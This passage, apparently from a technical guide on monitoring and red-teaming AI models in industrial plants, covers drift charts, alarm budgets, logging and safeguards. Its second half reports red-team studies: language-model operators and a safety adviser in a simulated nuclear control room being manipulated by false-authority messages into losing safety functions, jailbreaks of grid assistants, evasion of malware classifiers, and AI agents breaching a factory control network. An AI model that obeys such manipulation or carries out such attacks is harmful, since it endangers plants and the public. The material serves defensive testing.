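A matching total, C⁻, adds up deviations below the average. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up, and engineers usually set it to half the shift they want to detect. The chart raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upper total grows as follows:

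| Day | Risk score | y | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (average shifts) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of the shift, although no single score was remarkable. The same chapter gives the average run lengths of both charts:

| True shift in the average | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
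|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 values | 465 values |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With one score a day, the CUSUM chart takes about ten days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the Shewhart chart takes six weeks. The CUSUM chart also goes longer between false alarms. The Shewhart chart detects large jumps slightly faster, so engineers often run both and accept a few more false alarms.

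A third option, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, plots a running average that gives each new score a weight λ and older scores gradually less weight. With λ = 0.2 and the same rate of false alarms as the CUSUM chart, it also takes about ten values to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and it is a little faster for larger shifts.

Problems are more likely just after a repair or an update, and a CUSUM chart can allow for this by starting both totals at h/2 instead of zero. The average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation then falls from 10.4 values to 6.4, while the average wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 values to 430.

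Retraining a model may also give its scores a new average and spread that nobody has yet measured. For such cases, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) suggests self-starting charts, which begin without a long history and improve as data accumulates. They are therefore weakest in the first days after an update, when an operator would most want a reliable monitor.

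### Why plant data spoils the textbook figures

The run lengths above assume that each value is independent of the previous one, which is rarely true of plant data. A generator bearing warms and cools slowly, so its temperature is always close to what it was 30 seconds earlier. If one reading is a little above average, the next dozen probably will be too, and a CUSUM chart adds them up as if each were independent evidence.

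Tyagi and Yadav (2021), in *Modified Mixed Exponentially Weighted Moving Average-Cumulative Sum Control Charts for Autocorrelated Process*, simulated how correlation between neighbouring values affects a chart that combines EWMA and CUSUM. With independent data, the average wait for a false alarm was 631 values. With a correlation of about 0.7 and the same limit setting, it fell to 72. The chart also took 14 values instead of 11 to detect a real shift of one standard deviation.

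Correlation between readings can also lead engineers to set a Shewhart chart's limits too tightly. They often estimate σ from the differences between neighbouring readings. If neighbours have a correlation ρ, this gives σ√(1 − ρ) instead of σ. With ρ = 0.72, limits meant to lie at three standard deviations lie at about 1.6, and about 11% of healthy readings fall outside them.

Tyagi and Yadav describe three remedies. Engineers can sample less often, which discards information. They can adjust the limits to allow for the correlation, although wider limits slow detection. Or they can fit a time-series model that predicts each reading from earlier ones, and chart the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted readings.

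Residuals are close to independent if the time-series model is good, but they can partly hide a lasting fault. Suppose the model predicts that each reading will keep 0.8 of the previous reading's deviation from the average. If a sensor starts reading one unit too high and stays there, the first residual is one unit too high. Each later prediction includes 0.8 of the error, so each later residual is only 0.2 units too high.

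The generator's forecast results are not independent even at one a day. Today's 30-day forecast shares 29 days with yesterday's, so a single failure can make many forecasts in a row right or wrong together. A month of daily results is therefore closer to one independent result than to 30. The safest way to set a chart's limits is to run it on several months of healthy plant data, count the alarms and adjust the limits until the number is acceptable.

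### The alarm budget

The alarm budget is the false-positive rate, fixed in advance, that a control room can handle. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the monitor makes a decision. Blakely considers a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29. A Shewhart chart with the usual limits would raise about eight a day at that pace, compared with one a year on the daily risk score.

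Widening the limits from 3 to about 3.3 standard deviations cuts the eight false alarms to three. It also roughly doubles the average wait to detect a shift of one standard deviation, from 44 values to 91.

The actual number of interruptions may be lower. Some detectors score a window of readings at a time, so they make fewer decisions a day and raise fewer alarms at the same false-positive rate. False positives in correlated data also tend to cluster, and an operator may experience each cluster as a single alarm.

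The earlier generator example, in which only one warning in twelve was right, is a case of a general formula. Write p for the share of samples that are abnormal, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose that 1 sample in 10,000 is abnormal, and the monitor catches 90% of those at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million samples, which is nearly a year's worth, it flags 90 of the 100 abnormal samples and about 1,000 normal ones, so about 8% of the alarms are real. Catching every abnormal sample would raise this only to about 9%. For half the alarms to be real at the 90% detection rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or about one false alarm every four days.

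Control rooms can handle far more than three alarms a day. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console in steady running, which works out at 144 a day. It rates more than two every ten minutes as poor. The interval is ten minutes because an operator needs about that long to assess a problem, act on it and see the process respond. Emerson, which sells control systems, cites industry guidance that an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour, or 288 a day, in the long run. Some of these targets come from the third edition of a guide by EEMUA, an association of equipment users, so plants should check them against the fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

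Three false alarms a day from one model monitor would be 2% of the target of 144 alarms a day, and 29 would be 20%. But a plant with 50 models, each with its own monitor at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would reach the target from false alarms alone.

Too many alarms can make people stop responding to them. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, and investigators found that operators routinely ignored alarms. According to HPOG, a human-performance group in the oil and gas industry, the plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day and 8,500 during one incident.

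Many warnings from a model monitor shouldn't be control-room alarms. IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, and an operator can't retrain a model during a shift. A drift warning might also stay on for weeks while engineers work on the model. It would count as a stale alarm after about 24 hours, and the stricter of the published targets is fewer than five stale alarms. It makes more sense to send drift warnings to the engineers responsible for the model and keep alarms for urgent cases, such as a model driving a valve towards its limit. CISA suggests showing a model's performance on the operators' existing screens, which doesn't require an alarm.

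### Changes that leave the inputs alone

Real drift changes P(y | X) but can leave P(X) unchanged. Suppose that switching to a tougher bearing cuts the chance of failure within 30 days, at a vibration of 7 mm/s, from 40% to 5%.

No monitor that uses only the model's inputs and outputs can detect this. The model's output is a fixed function of its inputs, g(X), so if the inputs keep the same distribution, the outputs do too. Any statistic that a monitor calculates from X and g(X) therefore behaves exactly as it did when the model was right:

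P(alarm | relation changed) = P(alarm | nothing changed)

The monitor will still raise alarms, but only at its usual false-positive rate. More of the same data doesn't help, because it contains no difference to detect. In practice, a new bearing may alter the vibration slightly and set off an input monitor, but operators can't rely on that.

The missing information has to come from another source, such as confirmed outcomes or a maintenance record that mentions the new bearing. Engineers can also measure wear more directly, for example by checking the amount of metal in the lubricating oil. If the metal content falls sharply while vibration stays the same, they have reason to doubt the forecasts.

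### Late and missing answers

If the crew fits the new bearing on 1 March, nobody can fully score that day's forecast until 31 March. A CUSUM chart that needs ten roughly independent scores would then raise an alarm around 9 April, after the plant had acted on bad forecasts for 40 days. Even that date is optimistic, because the forecasts overlap and their scores are therefore not independent.

The earliest results are also misleading. A forecast's outcome is known as soon as the generator fails, but if it doesn't fail, the outcome is known only after 30 days. Ten days after the change, the only new forecasts with a known outcome are therefore those followed by a failure. An engineer who scored only these would conclude that the generator always fails. To avoid this, the engineer has to wait until 30 days have passed for every forecast in the batch.

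Failures may also be too rare to measure the model's detection rate precisely. If a plant has five failures in a year and the model predicts four, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%. The model could become considerably worse the following year without anyone being able to show it.

Successful maintenance can erase the evidence that a warning was right. Suppose a model covers a fleet of generators and issues 20 warnings in a year, each for a different bearing. The crew replaces all 20 bearings, 15 of which would otherwise have failed, and none of the new ones fails. Two other bearings fail without a warning. The model was right in 75% of its warnings and detected 15 of 17 impending failures, or 88%. But the log contains 20 warnings with no subsequent failure and two failures without a warning, so a naive count would treat the model as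 wrong every time.

Retraining on this log would make the model worse. The log contains 15 cases in which dangerous vibration was followed by 30 days without a failure, so the next version would learn to treat such vibration as harmless.

The log should therefore record "part replaced" as a separate outcome from "no failure", and engineers should leave those cases out of a simple error count. They can recover some of the missing ground truth by grading the wear on every bearing the crew removes, although even a badly worn bearing might have lasted another 30 days. For cheap pumps with a spare on standby, a plant could ignore a random sample of warnings and count how many of those pumps fail. This gives an unbiased estimate of how often the warnings are right, but few managers would take that risk with a generator.

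### What to log

A good log also lets engineers investigate a single mistake. The fictional record below has the timestamp, inputs, outputs and distinct AI identity that CISA recommends, plus the model version, the operator's response and the outcome.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 May, 06:00:00; latest sensor reading at 05:59:30 |
| Inputs | Vibration 7.1 mm/s; bearing temperature 68°C; load 92% |
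| Output | Risk score 81; "replace bearing" |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Identity | generator-forecast-02, an account that only this model uses |
| Operator action | Shift supervisor accepted at 06:20; crew replaced bearing on 6 May |
| Outcome, added later | Workshop found almost no wear on the old bearing |

The score of 81 was far above the Shewhart limit of 65, so the monitor had raised an alarm too. The supervisor took this as further evidence of a worn bearing.

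To find out what went wrong, an engineer first reruns version 3.2 on the logged inputs. The score is again 81, which suggests that the log is accurate and that the plant was in fact running version 3.2. A different score would have suggested an unrecorded update or an altered log.

The engineer then looks at the inputs. Recorded vibration stayed at about 7 mm/s after the crew fitted the new bearing, which is suspicious. A handheld meter gives 4.0 mm/s. With that value in place of 7.1, version 3.2 outputs a score of 49, so the fault was in the reading. Recorded vibration had jumped by 3.1 mm/s on the afternoon of 3 May, when, according to the maintenance file, a technician replaced the sensor's transmitter and entered the wrong zero point.

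Gaps in the log would have made this much harder. If the log had omitted the model version, the engineer couldn't have repeated the calculation with confidence. The historian might have supplied missing inputs, but historians often compress or average data, so the stored values can differ from those the model received. If the model had shared an account with the maintenance planners, it might have been unclear whether the model or a planner made the recommendation.

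Language models are harder to investigate in this way because developers usually build in some randomness, as CISA explains, so the same input can produce different answers. The log therefore needs the full text of the input and the answer, the model's settings, and any documents the model retrieved.

Storage is rarely a good reason to log less. A model that reads 50 inputs every 30 seconds produces about a million records a year, and at eight bytes per value the inputs take about 420 megabytes. An operator can easily keep these records for longer than the EU's six-month minimum.

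The log also needs protection, because an intruder who can edit it can hide other changes. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network by one-way transfer. If the plant copies the log out this way, an intruder in the OT network could add false records to the copy but couldn't change the ones already sent.

### Responding to an alarm

Staff can respond fairly slowly to an alarm about a read-only model. They mark the generator forecasts as suspect, check the sensors and return to the ordinary maintenance schedule until engineers find the cause. A model that controls equipment needs safeguards that work before anyone reads the alarm.

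Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) lists checks that Michael Hoffman recommends putting between the AI and the controller. Hoffman wrote a 2026 survey report for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The checks should reject values outside the equipment's limits, cap how fast a value can change, and flag anything outside the normal operating range. A person should approve changes that affect safety.

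Suppose a model sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks. Engineers allow a dose between 0.5 and 2.0 mg per litre and a change of at most 0.1 every ten minutes, and the dose is now 1.0. If the model outputs 3.5, a check rejects it and the dose stays at 1.0. Trimming the value to the nearest permitted dose would be riskier, because a broken model could then hold the dose at 2.0 indefinitely. If the model outputs 1.9, the check accepts it, but the limit on changes means the dose takes 90 minutes to reach that level. That leaves time for a separate chlorine analyser to raise an alarm and for an operator to step in.

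These checks work whether the cause is drift, a faulty sensor or an intruder. But a dose of 1.9 could be wrong for that day's water, and the checks would still eventually let it through. The cap on the rate of change also delays a correct response to a sudden change in the water. The checks should run on equipment that the model cannot reconfigure, because otherwise an intruder who takes over the model could switch them off.

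Human approval suits decisions that can wait a few minutes, but nobody could usefully approve every correction in a loop that makes one each second. For AI that changes control logic, CISA suggests using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state as triggers for a person to intervene.

If the model is no longer fit for use, the plant goes to fallback. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a rule that triggers fallback on every flagged sample would do so by mistake about three times a day. If the rule requires three flagged samples in a row, the chance that any given three are all false positives is one in a billion, provided they are independent. Correlated data makes such runs far more likely, so engineers should test the rule on past records. They should also set a stricter condition for returning to the model than for leaving it, so that the plant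 doesn't switch back and forth. The IChemE Safety Centre's definition of an alarm flood also uses two thresholds. A flood can begin at more than ten alarms in ten minutes, but it ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

When control passes from the model to a conventional controller that has been idle, the controller may start from an old valve position and jolt the process. Engineers therefore usually make it track the current position while the model is running. The plant's instructions for bypassing the model should include checking the sensors, because the conventional controller may rely on the same faulty reading that caused the model's error.

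## Red-team exercises: how they are run and what they have found

Dose limits, rate caps and fallback rules protect a plant only if an intruder can't bypass them. A red team tests this by trying to cause a specific harm.

Few red-team exercises on industrial models are public, and the ones with detailed results took place entirely in software. Their targets include a neural network that calculates power flows and language models that act as control-room staff. No results appear to be public for a model in use at a working plant.

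### Planning and running an exercise

Suppose a waterworks wants to red-team the model that sets its chlorine dose. All numbers for this exercise are illustrative.

The managers first choose the harm they want to rule out, which is water leaving the works with less than 0.2 mg of chlorine per litre for more than 30 minutes, because germs could then survive in the pipes. The existing dose limits of 0.5 to 2.0 mg per litre don't prevent this. When dirt in the river water uses up 0.8 mg per litre, a permitted dose of 0.6 mg per litre leaves no chlorine in the water.

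The managers then decide what the attacker knows and can change. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that NIST published in 2025 supplies the usual terms. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and see the outputs, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. NIST also distinguishes attackers by what they control, such as the training data, the model itself or the inputs it receives in service. The waterworks assumes a grey-box intruder who can read the historian and alter the readings of one sensor, which measures how cloudy the water is. The intruder can't change the model or the separate chlorine analyser.

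The result depends largely on these assumptions. An intruder who also controlled the analyser could hide the harm from everyone, while one who couldn't alter any reading would probably fail.

Knowledge of the process matters as much as knowledge of the model. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, explain that causing precise physical damage requires both a hacker's skills and an engineer's understanding of the plant. Some past attackers spent as long as seven months inside a network before they struck. Cary and Cebul recommend guarding the historian because attackers could use its data to build a model of the process and rehearse on it. A red team that includes the plant's own engineers starts with this knowledge. This makes the test demanding, but the team should record the advantage, because its success would show what a very well-informed attacker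 could do.

The team should attack a replica, because even exploring a live plant's network can be dangerous. Cary and Cebul cite a 2014 case in which malware that gathers information about industrial networks reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown by accident. The waterworks connects a copy of the model, with the same dose limits and type of controller, to a simulated treatment process. Before the attacks begin, engineers feed a few weeks of plant records into the replica and check that it chooses the doses the real system chose. If the replica differs from the plant, the results can mislead. For example, if it lacks one of the plant's alarms, an attack will look easier than it would be on the real system.

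Cyber red teams work under rules of engagement, a written agreement on what they may touch and when they must stop. The waterworks forbids any connection to the live network and requires a supervisor's approval before the team moves a real pump on the testbed. If the team finds a weakness that also exists in the live plant, it must report the weakness the same day instead of waiting for the final report.

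The team scores each attempt by its physical consequence, here the simulated chlorine level, because the size of the model's error is a poor measure of harm. *PLCBench* (2026) describes a related problem in attacks by AI agents on industrial controllers, where a valid command may be irrelevant to the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or its effect may be too weak to last. An error in a model's output can similarly fade away, while even a small error can do harm when conditions are already poor.

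The red team needs ordinary runs for comparison. If chlorine falls too low in 2 of 40 runs without an attack, then 3 of 40 with one is weak evidence that the attack had an effect, while 12 of 40 would be much stronger evidence.

The waterworks could retrain the model on the manipulated readings, but this may not be enough. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For more than a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress on preventing them. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise designers to add layers of protection around the model rather than rely on it being secure. The waterworks adds a rule outside the model that raises the dose and alerts the operator whenever the separate analyser reads below 0.3.

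In the retest, the team repeats the 40 attempts and then uses its knowledge of the new rule to look for new ones. If it only repeated the old attempts, it might approve a repair that a slightly different attack would defeat. The engineers also check that the repaired system still works on ordinary days, since the new rule could cause overdosing whenever the analyser reads slightly low.

Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, automate this cycle for a plant detector. One program learns to disrupt a simulated process without detection, and the detector then trains on the attacks it missed. This allows far more rounds than people could manage. However, a detector trained against one automated attacker may still be weak against another, so someone else should run the final test.

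### How the target changes the exercise

NIST sorts attacks on predictive models into three types. Evasion attacks use misleading inputs to fool a finished model, poisoning attacks corrupt the model or its training data, and privacy attacks extract confidential information. For generative models such as language models, NIST adds direct prompting, in which the user is the attacker, and indirect prompt injection, in which the attack is in material the model reads. It also covers supply-chain attacks, in which the model or one of its components is already compromised when it arrives.

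| Target | What the attacker may control | Main categories | Harm to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses sensor data | Some readings; stored training data | Evasion, poisoning | Unsafe valve position or missed equipment failure |
| Plant detector | Some readings; training data; the process itself | Evasion, poisoning | Damage without an alarm, or so many false alarms that operators stop responding |
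| Language-model assistant | Requests, messages or documents | Direct prompting, indirect prompt injection, supply chain | A person acts on unsafe advice |
| Language-model agent | The same, plus results from its software tools | The same | The agent takes an unsafe action |

Someone who attacks a plant detector has to cause damage and avoid an alarm. The team should count an attempt as a success only if it does both, because a disturbance too weak to trigger the detector may also be too weak to hurt the plant. Cary and Cebul also describe the opposite tactic, in which the attacker triggers false alarms until operators stop taking real ones seriously. An exercise that counts only missed attacks would overlook this tactic.

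An attacker without access to any sensor could still mislead a language model with a convincing message from someone posing as a supplier. The model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the red team has to repeat each attempt several times before it can conclude much from a refusal.

### Tests on numerical models

Grid operators need to predict voltages across the grid before they change power stations' output. Solving the AC power flow equations gives an accurate answer, but a neural network trained on past solutions gives an approximate one faster. In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) searched for conditions in which one of these neural networks is badly wrong.

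The target was a published design that Parker trained on 48,600 solved cases for a standard test grid with 14 connection points. Parker had white-box access. The search could change the generators' power output and voltage within their normal limits, but could not change customers' demand.

The most worrying cases are those where the neural network predicts an acceptable voltage but the equations give one that is much too low, because an operator relying on the network would think the grid was healthy. The lower limit on this grid was 94% of the nominal voltage. Parker looked for cases in which the network predicted at least 94% and the true value was 90% or less, and 65 of 90 searches found one. Most needed a change to only two or three inputs. The smallest was a change of 4% of nominal voltage at one generator.

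The other 25 searches ended without an answer. This doesn't show that the model was safe in those cases, because the method searches outwards from a starting point and can miss solutions elsewhere. Parker suggests adding training cases with voltages near the lower limit but leaves that to later work, so there was no retest.

An ordinary test exposed larger errors than the attack did. The model had trained only on the intact grid. On 200 regular test cases, which included grids with one or two components out of service, its mean squared error was 7.2, compared with 0.8 on the 92 adversarial cases. A utility that ordered a red-team exercise but never tested the model with a line out of service would have missed these larger errors. The adversarial cases, however, showed that the model could fail even on the intact grid.

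*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing the security classifiers that energy companies use to detect malware and intrusions. The framework runs a set of attacks automatically, scores them and logs the settings so that an auditor can repeat the test. A full run takes less than 15 minutes on ordinary hardware.

Alevcan and colleagues attacked a malware classifier that they had trained on a public collection of Windows programs. The simulated attacker could see the classifier's verdicts but not its internal workings. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 47.1%, which is slightly worse than guessing, since about half the files were malicious. A more elaborate attack reduced accuracy only to 56.3%. A red team that relied on the more elaborate method alone would have underestimated the classifier's weakness.

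The drop is an upper bound because real malware has to run, and Alevcan and colleagues altered the numbers that describe each file without building working programs that matched them. Their attack success rate of 52.9% also includes the 11.8% of files that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so the attack itself added about 41 percentage points. They recommend training on altered examples and combining different kinds of detector, but they didn't test either.

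They also conclude that intrusion detectors on industrial networks are vulnerable to these attacks and fall within the AI Act's high-risk category for critical infrastructure. The experiment can't support the first claim because it used no industrial data. The second claim is doubtful because the European Commission's examples exclude tools used only for cybersecurity.

### Tests on language models

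The most detailed public exercise on language models in plant operation is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), in which a team of five AI operators ran a nuclear plant from a simulated control room. A senior operator had the final say, two others ran the reactor and turbine sides, a fourth did minor work in the field, and a safety adviser reviewed decisions. In each run, one language model played all five roles. Fixed rules classified each action by its likely impact, and the more serious ones needed approval from a simulated human supervisor.

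The attacker, also a language model, had no valid login or direct access to the controls and could only send messages. It wrote as an outsider, as someone posing as a manager or maintenance worker, as a compromised supplier, or through a compromised AI helper. It could send up to ten messages per session and received a short summary of the effect after each one.

An attack counted as successful only if the simulated reactor lost one of six critical safety functions, such as core cooling. The simulator determined this from the state of the plant, so nobody had to judge whether text sounded harmful. Lee and colleagues separately recorded unsafe actions that occurred without an attack. They also logged every message and decision in a form that reveals tampering.

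The exercise had two versions. In one, the attacker wrote new messages for each model. In the other, the same 149 recorded sessions were replayed against every model.

| Model playing the operators | Attacks that succeeded, new messages | Attacks that succeeded, replayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Not tested | 12.1% |
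| Qwen3.5 35B | Not tested | 11.4% |

The two methods rank Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini in opposite orders. With new messages, Claude Haiku 4.5 was clearly the weaker, across 574 sessions per model. In the replay it had the lowest rate of the four models, although only four sessions separated it from GPT-5.4 mini. Recorded messages can't respond to the operators, so a replay probably understates what a live attacker could achieve. The mix of sessions also differed, which may explain part of the difference in results. A plant that chose its model from the replay alone could easily pick the wrong one.

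Lee and colleagues also switched ten defences on and off, including a check on who had sent a message, a rule that two operators must agree on serious actions, and a lock on forbidden alarm changes. In normal operation with the safety adviser present, turning on all ten cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 13 of 72 sessions to 1, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 the number rose from 24 to 31.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the same defences can protect one model and weaken another. The evidence for harm is weak, though the evidence for protection is strong. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as 24 versus 31 more than one time in five, and across all conditions the defences raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate by only 2.1 percentage points. A safer conclusion is that the defences had no measurable effect on that model. An operator who replaces the language model behind an assistant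 still needs to repeat the red-team exercise, even if every safeguard stays the same.

A possible reason for the difference appears in the logs. The safety adviser is a language model, and when people falsely claimed authority, the Claude version approved many requests that the GPT version vetoed. The attacker could therefore persuade the adviser, which was part of the defence, just as it could persuade any other operator.

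These percentages don't measure the chance that an attack on a real reactor would succeed. The simulator is abstract and text-based, and it doesn't reproduce reactor physics. All four language models are fairly small, and each was tested on each replayed session only once.

Hammadia, Rea and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations*, assumed the attacker was an authorised user, such as a grid operator, seeking advice that would break one of nine NERC reliability standards. They tested three older models with three methods of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. The attacks succeeded 33.1% of the time overall, with rates of 0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 44% for GPT-4o mini and 55% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

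In this experiment, an attack succeeded if the chatbot produced text that broke a rule. The experiment didn't test whether anyone would follow the advice or how doing so would affect the grid. An operator who wants to break the rules may also have easier ways to do so than persuading a chatbot to recommend it. The experiment didn't cover what is probably the more serious case, an honest operator whose assistant has read a planted document.

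Claude 3.5 Haiku's perfect score is also weak evidence that it would resist the control-room attacks. In *NRT-Bench*, a later model from the same family failed in more than a third of the sessions with new messages. Much of the attacker's success in those sessions came from ordinary-looking instructions from people who seemed entitled to give them. A model that reliably refuses openly improper requests may still obey such instructions.

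### National test facilities

American national laboratories are building places to run more realistic exercises, but they have published few findings so far.

Idaho National Laboratory started TAIGR, a voluntary programme to test AI for power grids. The programme can use the laboratory's full-scale test grid, which runs at up to 138 kilovolts (Huffman, 2025, *TAIGR*). At its first workshop, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to assess the risks of the AI tools they were keen to sell. The working groups still had to develop the test procedures.

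Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory offers a software testbed called Mjölnir. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities and vendors can upload a model and run adversarial tests on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or leak confidential data, and how it performs when something else has failed. Users can also compare several models on the same tests.

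A second Livermore testbed, Stormbreaker, covers language models and agents. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), users can change one component, such as the instructions or the available tools, and measure the effect, or they can make a task steadily harder until the model fails. A utility could use the first method to examine the question about defences from *NRT-Bench*, by keeping its safeguards fixed and changing only the model.

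NLR, another US national laboratory, describes a similar project for local power networks on its *security of artificial intelligence* page. It is working with Cornell Tech on a red-teaming framework that involves the AI's developers, and plans hardware-in-the-loop tests for a later phase.

Few red-teaming results are public, but operators may still be testing their models. A utility that finds a weakness it can't fully repair has good reason to keep quiet about it. As a result, outsiders can't tell how often these exercises find something serious, or whether the repairs last. A waterworks whose team succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts, for example, has no published result from a similar plant to compare that with.

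### AI as the attacker

Some similar-sounding exercises use AI to attack a plant's equipment rather than test an AI model, and the plant may have no industrial model at all. The best-known recent example comes from the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a test on an isolated copy of a factory network, which Booz Allen built in its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The network had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The AI models met all eight objectives the firm set. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports the same result. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found the robotic arm and moved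 it.

The models' operators told them which parts of the network were in scope but gave them no source code or engineering documents. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek press report that dates the study to 6 October, adds that the operators also gave general directions. The models had to stop for human approval before exploiting any weakness or causing any physical effect. Booz Allen used two leading models, which it declined to name, and the findings are preliminary.

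Firewalls and network separation slowed the models down, and in one run a local setting on the equipment prevented a remote motor start. The models often found another route. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own commands, as a skilled engineer could have done, but much faster than a team of specialists.

The figure of eight objectives out of eight leaves out failed attempts along the way, so it is not a success rate. A plant with no default passwords might also take longer to compromise. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* article reports that the firm sells a product that diverts AI attackers towards decoys.

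For an operator planning to red-team an industrial model, the Booz Allen test mainly affects which attacker to simulate. In 2020, Cary and Cebul could treat the months of preparation and the rare mix of skills as real barriers. The Booz Allen result suggests that an intruder with a capable AI model may need far less time and expertise to reach the control network. There is also some evidence from a real intrusion. Help Net Security cites a report from the security company Dragos about an attack on Mexican government organisations, in which commercial AI identified a water-sector system as a possible route to OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

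However, moving a robotic arm once is easier than holding a chemical process in a harmful state while its controllers counteract the change. The waterworks could therefore assume that an intruder can reach the control network and let its red team start there. It could run the exercise twice, with and without the plant's process data, to learn how much of its protection depends on attackers not having that data.

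### The dispute over what red-teaming proves

Critics of red-teaming argue that it produces anecdotes, because a team tries only a few dozen attacks out of a practically unlimited number. One successful attack shows that the model has a weakness, but if every attack fails, the exercise shows only that this team didn't find a weakness with the time and access it had. A different team might succeed, and nobody can say what share of the possible attacks the exercise covered, because nobody can list them all.

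Sinha and colleagues defend AI red-teaming but agree that it is immature. They say it lacks formal procedures, realistic imitation of attackers and good tools, and they want to borrow these from cyber red-teaming, which has had decades to develop them. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported planning the engagement in advance or scanning the surrounding system for weaknesses.

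Sinha and colleagues argue that attackers don't care whether the flaw they use is in the AI or in ordinary software. They are responding to the objection that AI differs too much from ordinary software for cybersecurity methods to work, and that those methods would impose the wrong structure on a young field. People who object on these grounds would prefer separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues' argument is persuasive for industrial models, because an intruder who can send commands directly to the chlorine pump doesn't need to fool the model that sets the dose. A team that tested only the model would miss that weakness.

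Of the 149 replayed sessions in *NRT-Bench*, 50 defeated at least one of the four language models, but none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues infer that the models have different weaknesses. They add that a panel of all four, in which any member can veto an action, would have blocked all of these attacks, though they call this an upper bound.

Chance could produce almost the same pattern. Suppose each model failed at random, at its own measured rate, regardless of what the messages said. The expected number of sessions that defeat at least one model would be

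149 × (1 − 0.886 × 0.913 × 0.879 × 0.886) ≈ 55

The expected number that defeat all four would be about 0.02. The actual counts were 50 and 0. These totals don't show that the models have different weaknesses, though they may well have them. To find out, Lee and colleagues would have to run each session many times and check whether the same messages keep defeating the same model.

This supports the critics, and so does a result on attempts to hide a pressure alarm. With new messages, these attempts succeeded less than 15% of the time against the two models tested, and Lee and colleagues listed them among the attacks that the system reliably resists. In the replay against the next model, Gemma, the attempts succeeded in 7 of 18 sessions, so the apparent resistance didn't extend to that model.

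But the exercise also measured the effect of GPT-5.4 mini's defences using a comparison group. Successful attacks fell from 13 without the defences to 1 with them. Lee and colleagues released the simulator and the recorded attacks, so another team can check the result or test a repaired system on the same messages. Parker's cases are even stronger evidence, because anyone can put the inputs into the power-flow equations and confirm that the neural network is wrong.

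Red-teaming is therefore good at proving that a weakness exists and can measure whether a repair works against known attacks, but it cannot reliably show that no weaknesses remain. The defenders respond by making it one part of a wider testing programme. Parker's results support this approach, since the ordinary test cases revealed larger errors than the attacks did.

Suppose the team fails in all 40 attempts of the waterworks' retest. The managers can then say that a team with the historian's data and control of one sensor could not push chlorine below the limit on a replica of the current system. They can't use this result to estimate the probability that a real attack would fail, partly because 40 attempts are few and real attackers don't choose their methods at random.

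## Detector benchmarks: simulated plants compared with real ones

Detector benchmarks have far more data than red-team exercises, which usually involve too few attempts to produce reliable success rates. A recording of one plant can contain hundreds of thousands of labelled samples. But many recordings come from simulators, and detectors that do well on a simulated plant have often done much worse on a real one. Some common scoring methods also make poor detectors look good.

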